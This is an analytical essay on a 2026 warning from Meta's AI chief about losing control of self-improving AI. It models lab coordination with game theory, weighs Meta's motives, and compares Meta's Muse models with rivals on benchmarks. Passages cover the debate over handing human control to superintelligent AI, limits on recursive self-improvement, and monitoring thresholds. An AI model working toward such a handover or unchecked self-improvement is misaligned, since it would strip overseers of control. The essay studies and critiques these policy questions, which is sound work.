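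Much of Yank-Jacobs' case is about Zuckerberg's record. Altman and Amodei worried publicly about runaway AI in the 2010s, he writes, while Zuckerberg built social media platforms with little apparent thought for the consequences. In 2018 Zuckerberg promised to take a more active role in cleaning up abuse on Facebook. A year later he argued that platforms were taking too much responsibility for deciding what people could say. This history does little to show whether pacing would work, but it matters for whether rivals can trust him. A leader who changes his mind this easily might come to support pacing, but other companies would have reason to doubt that he would stick to it.

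### An illustration with two companies

Whether a change of position by Meta would matter depends on what each company stands to gain. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs, Meta's first and its rival's second in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Meta paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Meta races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Meta does better by matching its rival. If the rival paces, Meta gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing. If the rival races, Meta gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. The rival faces the same choice, so the situation is stable when both companies pace or both race, since neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

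In a stag hunt, each company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let *p* be the probability a company assigns to its rival pacing. On average, pacing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above one half. At 40%, pacing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. At 60%, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6. A believable signal from Meta that raised its rival's estimate from 40% to 60% would therefore move the rival from racing to pacing.

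Now suppose that a company racing alone gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than pacing at every value of *p*. Both companies race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no announcement about Meta's intentions can change the result. A regulator could change it by imposing a fine equivalent to 2 on any company that raced, which would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did.

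Coordination becomes harder with more companies, even in the stag hunt. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table, but pacing beats racing only if all four of a company's rivals pace too. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of pacing, all four will do so about 66% of the time, and pacing is still the better choice. At 80% each, the figure falls to about 41%, and racing is better. If one rival has publicly refused to pace, the probability that all four will is close to zero, which illustrates Forlini's point about the weakest link.

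The companies may also have different payoffs. If Meta would get 5 by racing alone and its rival only 3 by doing the same, Meta races whatever its rival does. The rival then does better by racing too, even though it would have preferred that both companies pace.

### Which payoffs fit the labs

If Zuckerberg's argument is right, customers and courts reward caution so well that a company pacing alone gets, say, 3 instead of 1. With the rest of the table unchanged, pacing would be each company's best choice whatever the others did, and coordination would be unnecessary. The success of the Muse agent despite Meta's delay gives this some support. But delaying one product by a few months to make it secure is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a lasting limit on the capabilities of future models. Zuckerberg also wrote in his August essay that a lab whose AI did not direct substantial compute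 towards improving itself would fall behind. On that view, a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors, so labs do need to coordinate.

The other labs' leaders said they wanted everyone to slow down, which fits the stag hunt, and so do some of their actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, writes that Amodei set out steps that Anthropic had already taken alone. OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had changed over time, and asked other labs to do the same so that outsiders could track progress. It also agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. These steps came after Meta's refusal, so Meta's absence had not stopped all movement towards pacing. But sharing a measurement is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and OpenAI released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

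How much a company gains by racing alone depends mainly on whether it can control what it builds. If it can, it may win most of the market, and a payoff of 5 looks realistic. If Wang is right that people could hardly control fully unconstrained self-improvement, the winner suffers the same disaster as everyone else, and 5 is far too high. Wang's warning could therefore matter even to companies that think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, by persuading them that winning the race is not worth it. The stag hunt is probably a better model of the danger Wang describes. But companies act on the payoffs they expect, and next year's revenue is much easier to foresee than a loss of control, so the labs may well behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

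The table also suggests that Zuckerberg's refusal was sincere. Meta benefits when its rivals pace, whether or not it does. If he had wanted to exploit their restraint, he could have endorsed pacing in public and raced in private. For the same reason, a promise from Meta to pace would prove little unless outsiders could check it, which makes shared measures like OpenAI's important.

### Whether Wang endorsed pacing

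Wang does not mention pacing in the passages that Giella and Lichtenberg quote. Leaving the "default path" could include slowing down, but the goal he names is greater human agency. His reply to Favreau gives two examples, the Muse delay and the call to put most compute into serving customers. Zuckerberg used the same two in September to argue against a coordinated slowdown.

Wang was not calling for a policy that Meta had rejected, so the simplest version of the charge fails. He seems to want companies to use AI differently. But limiting the compute that goes to self-improvement is also a form of restraint, and it has the same weakness as pacing. If one lab put most of its compute into RSI and pulled ahead, the others would feel pressure to follow. Meta's proposal is easier to keep to than pacing because compute that serves customers also earns money, but it would still work better if the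 labs agreed on it and could check one another.

Lichtenberg's report on the reaction to the essay, published the next day, includes no comment from Zuckerberg. It quotes the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly, who grouped Wang's warning with earlier ones from Anthropic and Musk and asked how many more warnings it would take to get the urgent response they deserved. The comparison flatters Meta, because Amodei and Musk had asked for a collective slowdown besides warning of the danger.

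A company can believe that everyone should slow down and still race, because slowing down alone would leave it worse off. That is a fair defence for a lab whose leader has said he wants a joint slowdown. Zuckerberg cannot use it while he maintains that no coordination is needed, and Wang did not offer it when he defended Meta. Meta could answer much of the charge by promising to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, and it would still be free to race if they refused.

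## Whether the warning serves Meta's interests or cuts against them

Wang's warning may have been good business for Meta. It drew attention to the company and set it apart from rivals whom critics accuse of planning to hand society over to AI. When Wang defended the warning, he also promoted a rule on compute that would suit a company with billions of users. The opposite view is that the warning is credible because it could hurt Meta, since it gave politicians a reason to restrict a business that Meta is spending heavily to build. Both views are partly inferred, because the people who come closest to holding them were making slightly different points.

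### What Meta could gain

Dario Amodei came closest to calling the warning self-interested. Three days after Wang's essay, he accused "some AI CEOs" of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He said they repeated slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. Amodei did not name Wang or Meta, and Wang is not a chief executive. But Wang had just called for technology that gives people "greater agency and empowerment", so the description fits him fairly well. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

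A broader form of the argument predates the essay by almost a year. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticised technology "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Wang fits only part of this description. He announced that superintelligence is arriving but attacked the idea that it is inevitable. He also wrote that a good outcome "likely involves the whole industry" changing course, whereas an advertisement for Meta would have presented the company as the exception. *Meta’s Chief AI Officer Sends Disturbing Warning* (Nash, 2026) quotes his passage in full.

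It is purely an inference that Wang wanted attention for Meta. His essay put Meta into a weekend of news about a rival's achievement, but much of the essay praised that rival's model, which he called "an alien mind that we don't understand" in a line Lichtenberg quotes. This was an odd way to promote the Muse agent, which depends on people trusting it with their health and money.

The compute rule is the best support for reading the warning as self-interested, although this too is an inference. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that Meta's investors cared about better products that increase engagement and sell more ads, and saw superintelligent models as a means to that end. A rule that reserves most compute for customers would require Meta to do roughly what those investors already wanted.

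Such a rule would also tie a company's research to the size of its customer base. If every company had to use at least 80% of its working chips to serve customers, it could use up to one unit of compute on self-improvement for every four that customers used. A company whose customers used 40 units could use only 10 for self-improvement, however many more chips it owned. Meta could always find more use for its chips by offering free agents to the people who already use its apps. This advantage would grow if the supply of compute caught up with demand, but it would be small at present because, by Zuckerberg's account, demand far exceeds supply, and the other big labs could probably fill their chips with customers' work too.

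### What the warning could cost

Several public figures treated the essay as a reason to act against the industry. Jon Favreau wanted elected officials to stop the labs from handing over control. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur and former presidential candidate, said that "the path of least resistance is that AI will take over many fields" and that the time to change course was now. Megyn Kelly asked for an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". None of the three named a particular law in the remarks the press quoted.

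Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, was much more specific. She asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of "the catastrophic consequences of inaction" before Congress regulated the industry. According to Giella, she wanted Congress to rein in the frontier labs, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She has backed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, and in September she and 40 other representatives called on President Trump to lead international work on AI safety.

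None of these people argued that Wang was credible because his warning went against Meta's commercial interests. Kelly and Ansari relied on his position. Kelly began her post, "This is the head of Meta's superintelligence lab", and Ansari wrote about scientists at the world's leading AI companies. They reasoned that such people know what the technology can do. The argument about Meta's interests is an inference from what they asked for. If Congress did what Ansari wants, Meta could not build the technology that Wang's division is named after, and an executive who invites that outcome probably has some motive besides profit.

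The warning probably did Meta modest harm, however. Ansari held her views before the essay, and Kelly complained that there had already been several such warnings. One more raised the chance of a strict law only a little, and Wang did not ask for such a law. A strict law would also apply to Meta's rivals, so Meta might lose sales but keep its competitive position.

Public hostility could do more immediate damage. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried that such centres would raise electricity costs. Meta needs many more data centres, and frightening people about AI is unlikely to help it build them.

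Wang took the popular side in opposing a handover of decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of such a handover because they feared it was adding to the backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible 2028 presidential candidate, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Wang's opposition therefore probably helped Meta, while his prediction about losing control could hurt it. The argument that a warning is more credible when it could hurt the speaker's company supports the prediction much better than the opposition.

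### Who accused Anthropic of planning a handover

The dispute began before Wang's warning. On 11 November Teslo reported that many people in San Francisco saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, and said they believed this sincerely, not as "marketing hype". Teslo's main example was an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

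Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly took the opposite side that month. Castro reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. He also said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", it was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Wang put "handover" in quotation marks, which suggests he borrowed the word from this debate.

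Citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, Mills reported on 25 November that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compared this to driverless cars. Once statistics show that a machine drives more safely than a person, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and the same reasoning could apply to medicine or disaster prevention. Mills also described an old product slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that called Anthropic's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

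She supported the charge with Amodei's remarks. Speaking about "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in February 2026, he had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

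This evidence shows that some people inside Anthropic support the idea, but not that the company plans to carry it out. Some of the accusers also had commercial interests. Mills quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who called the belief in a coming handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though he added that not everyone who holds it thinks a handover would be good. Anthropic had listed its shares only a week earlier, so its rivals had much to gain from doubts about it. Williams rejected Amodei's denial on 5 December, arguing that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit than he had. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's accusers give it too much credit for planning, and writes that "The Plan is No Plan".

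### Amodei's reply, and where it leaves Wang

Amodei responded the day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which might make decisions more efficiently but would still deprive people of self-determination. Axios stood by its reporting.

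His main defence was that Mills had confused letting AI govern society with letting it do a whole task by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought the first would be a terrible idea but had mixed views on the second, and accepted that society might need to slow some of this automation to protect jobs. He also wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously". The Straits Times notes that he did not say where the limit should be, and that Anthropic had told investors in its filing to go public that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next".

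The distinction is a good answer to the charge that Amodei wants an AI government. It does not address the possibility that people hand over control gradually, without any parliament voting for it. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. This objection applies as much to Meta as to Anthropic, since the Muse agent is meant to do tasks for people.

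Wang presents Meta as opposed to a handover, but Altman and Amodei present their companies the same way. His wording separates Meta from the opinions that Mills' sources described, though hardly from Anthropic's official position. He and Amodei are even closer on self-improvement. Wang doubts that people could control it if it were "fully unconstrained", and Amodei does not expect it to be safe if fully autonomous.

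If Wang was trying to make Meta look different, his essay did so mainly through its tone. Mills nevertheless presented Wang's sentence about the handover as part of the pushback against Anthropic's supposed vision, though she noted that the critics had not named the company. Meta therefore got some of the benefit of attacking a rival without doing so. Wang could not have planned for her article, which appeared three days later, but he could easily have guessed that readers would think of Anthropic.

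Amodei's complaint about slogans is partly fair to Wang, whose essay rejects a handover but gives no plan for avoiding one. Mowshowitz similarly writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." Meta does propose a compute rule, which is more than a slogan if the company keeps to it.

### OpenAI's limits and Meta's compute rule

OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", much as Wang had. They gave this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

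OpenAI wants the labs to agree on a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it had begun to publish the week before. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that labs must follow the same rules so that careful ones do not fall behind, and said OpenAI took on "a real competitive cost" when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September.

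Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is accurate for now, since a limit without a number does not stop anyone. Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of the labs, thought the post was excellent.

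Even so, OpenAI's proposal fits Wang's warning better than Meta's does. If someone added numbers to it, OpenAI's rule would stop a lab from building the vastly superior AI that Wang fears until the lab showed that people could control it. Meta's rule would let any lab build it as long as most of the lab's chips were serving customers at the time. This is a reason to suspect that Meta's commercial interests helped shape its proposal, whatever Wang's reasons for the warning.

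### Which rules help a company that is behind

Some of the press described Meta as a follower, meaning a company whose models trail the best. Whether slowing AI development would help a follower by holding back the leaders depends on how it is slowed.

Two companies, Leader and Follower, compete for a market in AI agents worth $100 billion a year. Leader's model scores 100 for quality and Follower's scores 90, but Follower's apps reach many more people. If the models are within five points, most customers choose the agent already in their apps, and Follower earns $60 billion. If the gap is wider, they choose the better model, and its owner earns $80 billion while the other company earns $20 billion.

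With no rule, both companies let their AI improve itself. Leader has a three-in-four chance of pulling away, which leaves Follower with $20 billion. Follower has a one-in-four chance of overtaking Leader and earning $80 billion. On average, Follower earns 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = $35 billion.

A freeze stops both models where they are. Follower stays ten points behind and earns $20 billion every year.

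A cap on self-improvement leaves the research to people. Progress is slower, and ideas spread as researchers publish and change jobs, so the gap shrinks to less than five points. Distribution then determines market share, and Follower earns $60 billion.

Under a ceiling, no model may score above 100. Leader has to stop improving its model, but Follower can keep improving until it catches up, so Follower again earns $60 billion.

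| Rule | Leader earns ($bn) | Follower earns ($bn) | Follower's change from no rule ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Freeze | 80 | 20 | −15 |
| Cap on self-improvement | 40 | 60 | +25 |
| Ceiling at 100 | 40 | 60 | +25 |

Suppose that Follower's chief scientist warns the public about AI, and that the warning leads to a law. If the law is a cap with probability *r* and otherwise a freeze, Follower gains 25*r* − 15(1 − *r*) = 40*r* − 15 on average, which is positive only if *r* is above 37.5%. Ansari's pause on advanced AI development resembles the freeze, and Zuckerberg's call to put compute into serving people resembles the cap. A follower would therefore want to warn the public and then push for a cap.

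Wang's behaviour fits this strategy only loosely. The passages of his essay that Giella, Lichtenberg and Nash quote do not mention the compute rule. He brought it up later, when defending himself against Favreau. Someone using the alarm to win support for a rule would probably have put the rule in the essay.

The other labs' proposals are harder to classify. OpenAI's thresholds work like the ceiling if followers are allowed to catch up to them, which would suit a follower better than a leader such as OpenAI. They could still favour the leaders if only the labs with the largest safety teams could prove that their safeguards were good enough. Amodei's plan to pace the frontier would act like a freeze if every lab slowed equally, and more like a ceiling if only the strongest models had to slow down. Zuckerberg rejected the plan before it was clear which it would be.

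The results also depend on the assumptions. If Leader took the whole market after pulling away, Follower could expect only 0.25 × 80 = $20 billion with no rule, so a freeze would cost it nothing. If Follower had more than a two-in-three chance of overtaking, it would do better with no rule than with a cap. And if the two models were already within five points of each other, a freeze would give Follower $60 billion at once. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta had caught up with its rivals. If he was right, Meta would have much less to fear from a freeze than a true follower would.

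Meta's actual proposal may also be too weak to work as a cap, because a large gain in efficiency could let a leader extend its lead using only a small share of its compute. A follower would then be back in the situation described in the table's first row. A follower that understood this would, for commercial reasons alone, ask for a stricter rule than Zuckerberg has proposed.

### What a motive can and cannot settle

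Wang's motives affect how strongly his warning counts as evidence of what he believes. Suppose there is a 60% chance he would write such an essay if he believed that people might lose control, and a 10% chance if he did not. Reading it should then multiply a reader's odds that he believes it by six. If Meta gained so much from the warning that there was a 50% chance he would write it without believing it, the odds should be multiplied by only 1.2.

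Neither figure shows whether Wang is right. Someone who profits from a warning may still be correct, so the warning has to be judged on its evidence. Wang's case rests on a computer-checked proof and on an inference from that proof to automated AI research, and anyone can examine the inference without knowing his motives. Harm to Meta's business wouldn't show that he is right either, since people sometimes make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false.

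The warning is slightly more credible because people with opposed interests agree. In the example, Leader and Follower want different rules, yet Amodei and Wang, who run competing labs, both doubt that AI could safely improve itself without human supervision. If either man had invented the danger to win a favourable rule, his rival would have had good reason to deny it. But both companies also raise money and sell products more easily if people believe that AI is about to become extraordinarily powerful. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that self-improvement needs limits, which would constrain both companies, than that superintelligence is close.

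## Whether Meta's models trailed their rivals

Several arguments about Wang's warning depend on how good Meta's models were. A company far behind its rivals is unlikely to be the first to build the AI that Wang fears, and an industry-wide freeze would keep it behind. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta had caught up. But the day after Wang's essay, the Hindustan Times ran the headline *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (2026).

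The newspaper did not name the rivals or the measure in that headline. It wrote in the summary below that traditional AI benchmarks had reached saturation, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. But testers have replaced many of the saturated benchmarks, and the leading models' scores on the newer ones still differed widely in November.

There is strong evidence that Meta's models scored lower than rivals' models on general tests, and fairly strong evidence that they contributed less to research. But the evidence on use suggests they did not attract fewer users.

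### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta's earlier models, the Llama series, had open weights and lagged behind the rest of the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Zuckerberg committed billions of dollars and poached researchers to catch up, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Meta says its overhaul began around August 2025, two months after the Scale AI deal.

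MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, after Meta had gone a year without releasing one. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares AI models, gave it 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Muse Spark ranked fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out many steps by itself. Meta presented the model as proof that its redesign worked and said it would build larger models on the same foundation.

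Meta quickly released new versions. Weiss (2026) reported in Fortune's *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that when Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July, Meta claimed it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the model a score of 51, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but nine points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.4 was already at least three months old, so this score is compatible with Meta's claim but puts Meta at least three months behind OpenAI.

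Meta was also catching up. Only two labs had a model above 50 on the index in early June, but six did by mid-July, including Meta, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Muse Spark 1.2 fifth on a test of realistic work tasks. Version 1.1 had done much worse on the same test a month earlier.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026. Its strongest setting, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62 on the index, and Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (66) and Claude Opus 5 (63). The public setting scored 61. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also gave OpenAI's new model 61. The two companies' models were about equal on a separate index of coding agents too. Five months after its first Muse model, Meta had caught up with OpenAI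 on the tests then in use.

### Muse Wonder and the claim to the frontier

On 12 October 2026 Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It trained them at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Muse Wonder Full is the stronger of the two, and at launch only subscribers to Meta's coding tool, Muse Code, could use it. Zuckerberg wrote on X that the new class of models "brings us to the frontier", and Wang wrote that Muse Wonder rivalled the big players. Meta's shares rose about 4% that afternoon.

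Meta claimed state-of-the-art results for personal and professional agents, memory and coding in its launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026). It emphasised tests of legal work, finding relevant details from earlier conversations, and persistence on long software projects. Forlini reports that Meta's models beat OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas including coding and memory, by the company's own figures.

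These figures are weak evidence of Meta's overall rank, because companies choose which results to advertise. Meta chose skills that a personal agent needs, which makes sense for its business but leaves out much of what other labs compete on. Its rivals used similar language a month later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called GPT-6.2 Astra the company's "new frontier model", and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised "frontier-level intelligence".

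Meta did address the common suspicion that developers tune models to do well on popular tests, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". It compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on two sets of tasks, one that it had targeted late in training and one that it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the targeted ones would predict, based on Muse Spark 1.3's results. Meta says this is because the newer model started from a larger and stronger base. The experiment is informative about Meta's progress, but it compares only Meta's own models, and Meta decided which tasks counted as unfamiliar.

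Independent results were also favourable at first. Forlini quotes Artificial Analysis calling the models "a material jump in intelligence over previous Meta models", though this too compares Meta with its own past. Chen (2026) compares Meta with its rivals in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reporting that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index. It tied with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, beat GPT-6 Astra (53) and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Chen writes for a small news site, but the GPT-6 Astra score matches the one in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published two weeks earlier.

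Forlini reports that Vals, another independent testing company, ranked Muse Wonder first on its cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks. The cybersecurity ranking matters for safety because hacking is one of the abilities that worry people most, but it covers a single skill and dates from mid-October, before Meta's main rivals released their next models.

When Zuckerberg said in October that Meta had reached the frontier, its best model was two points below the top score on the index then in use. On this evidence, he had good reason to make the claim.

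### What changed when the index changed

Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the tests when it launched version 5 of the index, which has nine tests in four groups of equal weight. In an interim update in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already removed a test that the best models had saturated and given more weight to private tests to prevent developers from gaming the index.

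The office-work group is mainly AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through projects that would take a person weeks and include thousands of source files. Two smaller tests cover business software and long PDF documents. The largest coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. The science group has 40 difficult physics questions and 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a computer. The last group tests reasoning and general knowledge and penalises models for inventing answers.

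Artificial Analysis runs the models itself, although other organisations wrote several of the tests. Scale AI, Wang's former company, helped create one of them. About 60% of the index now depends on tests with private questions or answers, which would be hard for developers to train on.

A company can advertise a first place on a test that adds little to its model's index score. FrontierCode counts for 15% of the index, so an improvement of 20 percentage points on it adds 3 points to a model's total. GDP.pdf, the PDF test, counts for 5%, so the same improvement adds only 1 point. Muse Wonder Full had the best GDP.pdf score in October, at 33%, but this added less than 2 points to its total.

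Meta's position was much worse on version 5. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored 50 at most. It had led GPT-6 Astra by three points on the previous version, but GPT-6 Astra now scored 57, at least seven points more. The change was even larger for Meta's September model, Muse Spark 1.3, which had been one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra and was now 20 points behind, with a score of 37 according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*.

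One possible explanation is that Meta had prepared its models well for the older, more public tests. The scores don't rule this out, but Muse Wonder Full had also done well on the mid-October index, which already included AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and gave extra weight to private tests.

The choice of tests probably explains more of the fall. Version 5 added a new coding test and a test of scientific research, and dropped the test of realistic work tasks on which Muse Spark 1.2 had ranked fifth. Meta's models remained strong at office work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Muse Wonder an AA-Briefcase rating of 1659, compared with 1609 for Carbon, the Google model that took first place on the whole index on 28 October. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812.

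AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings. If these work as they do in chess, Muse Wonder's 50-point lead over Carbon means that graders would prefer its work about 57% of the time. They would prefer its work to Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 29% of the time. Since Muse Wonder is this competitive at office work, most of its deficit on the index must come from coding, science and general knowledge.

Those are also the abilities that matter most for automating AI research, which consists largely of coding and experiments. Version 5 is therefore a better guide to how close Meta is to building such an AI than the tests on which Meta had looked level with OpenAI.

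### The position on 22 November

By the time Wang posted his essay, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon. The table gives each model's score on version 5 of the index at the effort setting where it scored highest. Effort settings control how long a model works on a task, and they can greatly affect its score and cost. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much.

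| Model | Developer | Date of score (2026) | Score | Lead over Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 27 October | 58 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 27 October | 57 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 27 October | 50 | 6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 27 October | at most 50 | at most 6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 28 October | 59 | 15 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 9 November | 44 | 0 |
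| Muse Ember | Meta | 9 November | 36 | −8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 62 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 61 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November | 65 | 21 |

The scores and rankings here come from Artificial Analysis. Meta's November scores are from *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's score is inferred from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places Neon third. The leader's score, from *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, uses version 5.0.1, a minor revision.

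Muse Wonder was therefore 21 points behind the leader, and Muse Wonder Full was at least 15 behind. Differences of about a point mean little, because one of the 40 physics questions is worth a quarter of a point on the index, and the published scores for Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 each rose by one point within three weeks. Such noise is far too small to explain the gap between Meta and the leaders.

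Meta also trailed rival models that were already available in mid-October. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Muse Wonder by 14 points and Muse Wonder Full by at least eight, while GPT-6 Astra beat them by 13 and at least seven. These comparisons are slightly fairer to Meta than those with rivals' November models, since Meta might have had its own successor nearly ready by then.

The gap in time is harder to measure because old and new models need scores on the same version of the index. GPT-6 Astra was available by 3 September, and its score of 57 on version 5 was still higher than any Meta model's on 22 November. Meta was therefore at least 80 days behind OpenAI. The lag could be longer, since OpenAI's earlier models may also have scored more than 50.

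The November releases also eroded Meta's lead on the benchmarks where its models had done best. Neon scored 1700 on AA-Briefcase, above Muse Wonder's 1659, and 33.4% on GDP.pdf, about the same as Muse Wonder Full's winning score in October.

Meta looked better on the price of its cheaper models. Muse Ember, which it released in November, scored 36 on the index at an average cost of $0.14 per task. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 got the same score for $0.41. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis still counted Meta among only three developers with a model whose score no cheaper model could match. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, about 190 times as much as Muse Ember. A company that wants to give billions of people a free agent may care more about having a cheap model than the highest-scoring one.

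However, Muse Ember has limits that matter for such an agent. It answered only 21.1% of the questions in the index's knowledge test correctly, the lowest share among models of similar ability, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. The benefit of this caution is that the model rarely makes things up.

Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored eleven points higher in October for $1.27. On these figures, a business had little reason to choose Muse Wonder for difficult work unless that work resembled the office tasks it was good at.

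The Hindustan Times headline was therefore accurate about general ability. Meta was closer to a follower that gains from a cap on self-improvement than to a company that had caught up. A freeze in November would have preserved a large gap between Meta and its rivals.

### Behind in research results

The Riemann proof and OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough in September both came from rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Meta's launch post for Muse Wonder highlighted professional expertise, memory, sustained effort and coding, but not solving open scientific problems.

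The index's science tests fit this pattern. When version 5 came out, GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both, with 63% on the research tasks and 72% on the physics questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was second on the research tasks, with 59%. A Meta model led only one of the nine tests, GDP.pdf.

Research results are less reliable than test scores for ranking labs, because they depend on what people try. Nobody knows what Levent Alpöge could have proved with Muse Wonder. Public test scores, however, leave out the models that labs keep private. OpenAI's September result came from an unreleased model, so the public scores may understate OpenAI's lead, and Meta could also have had stronger models that it had not shown.

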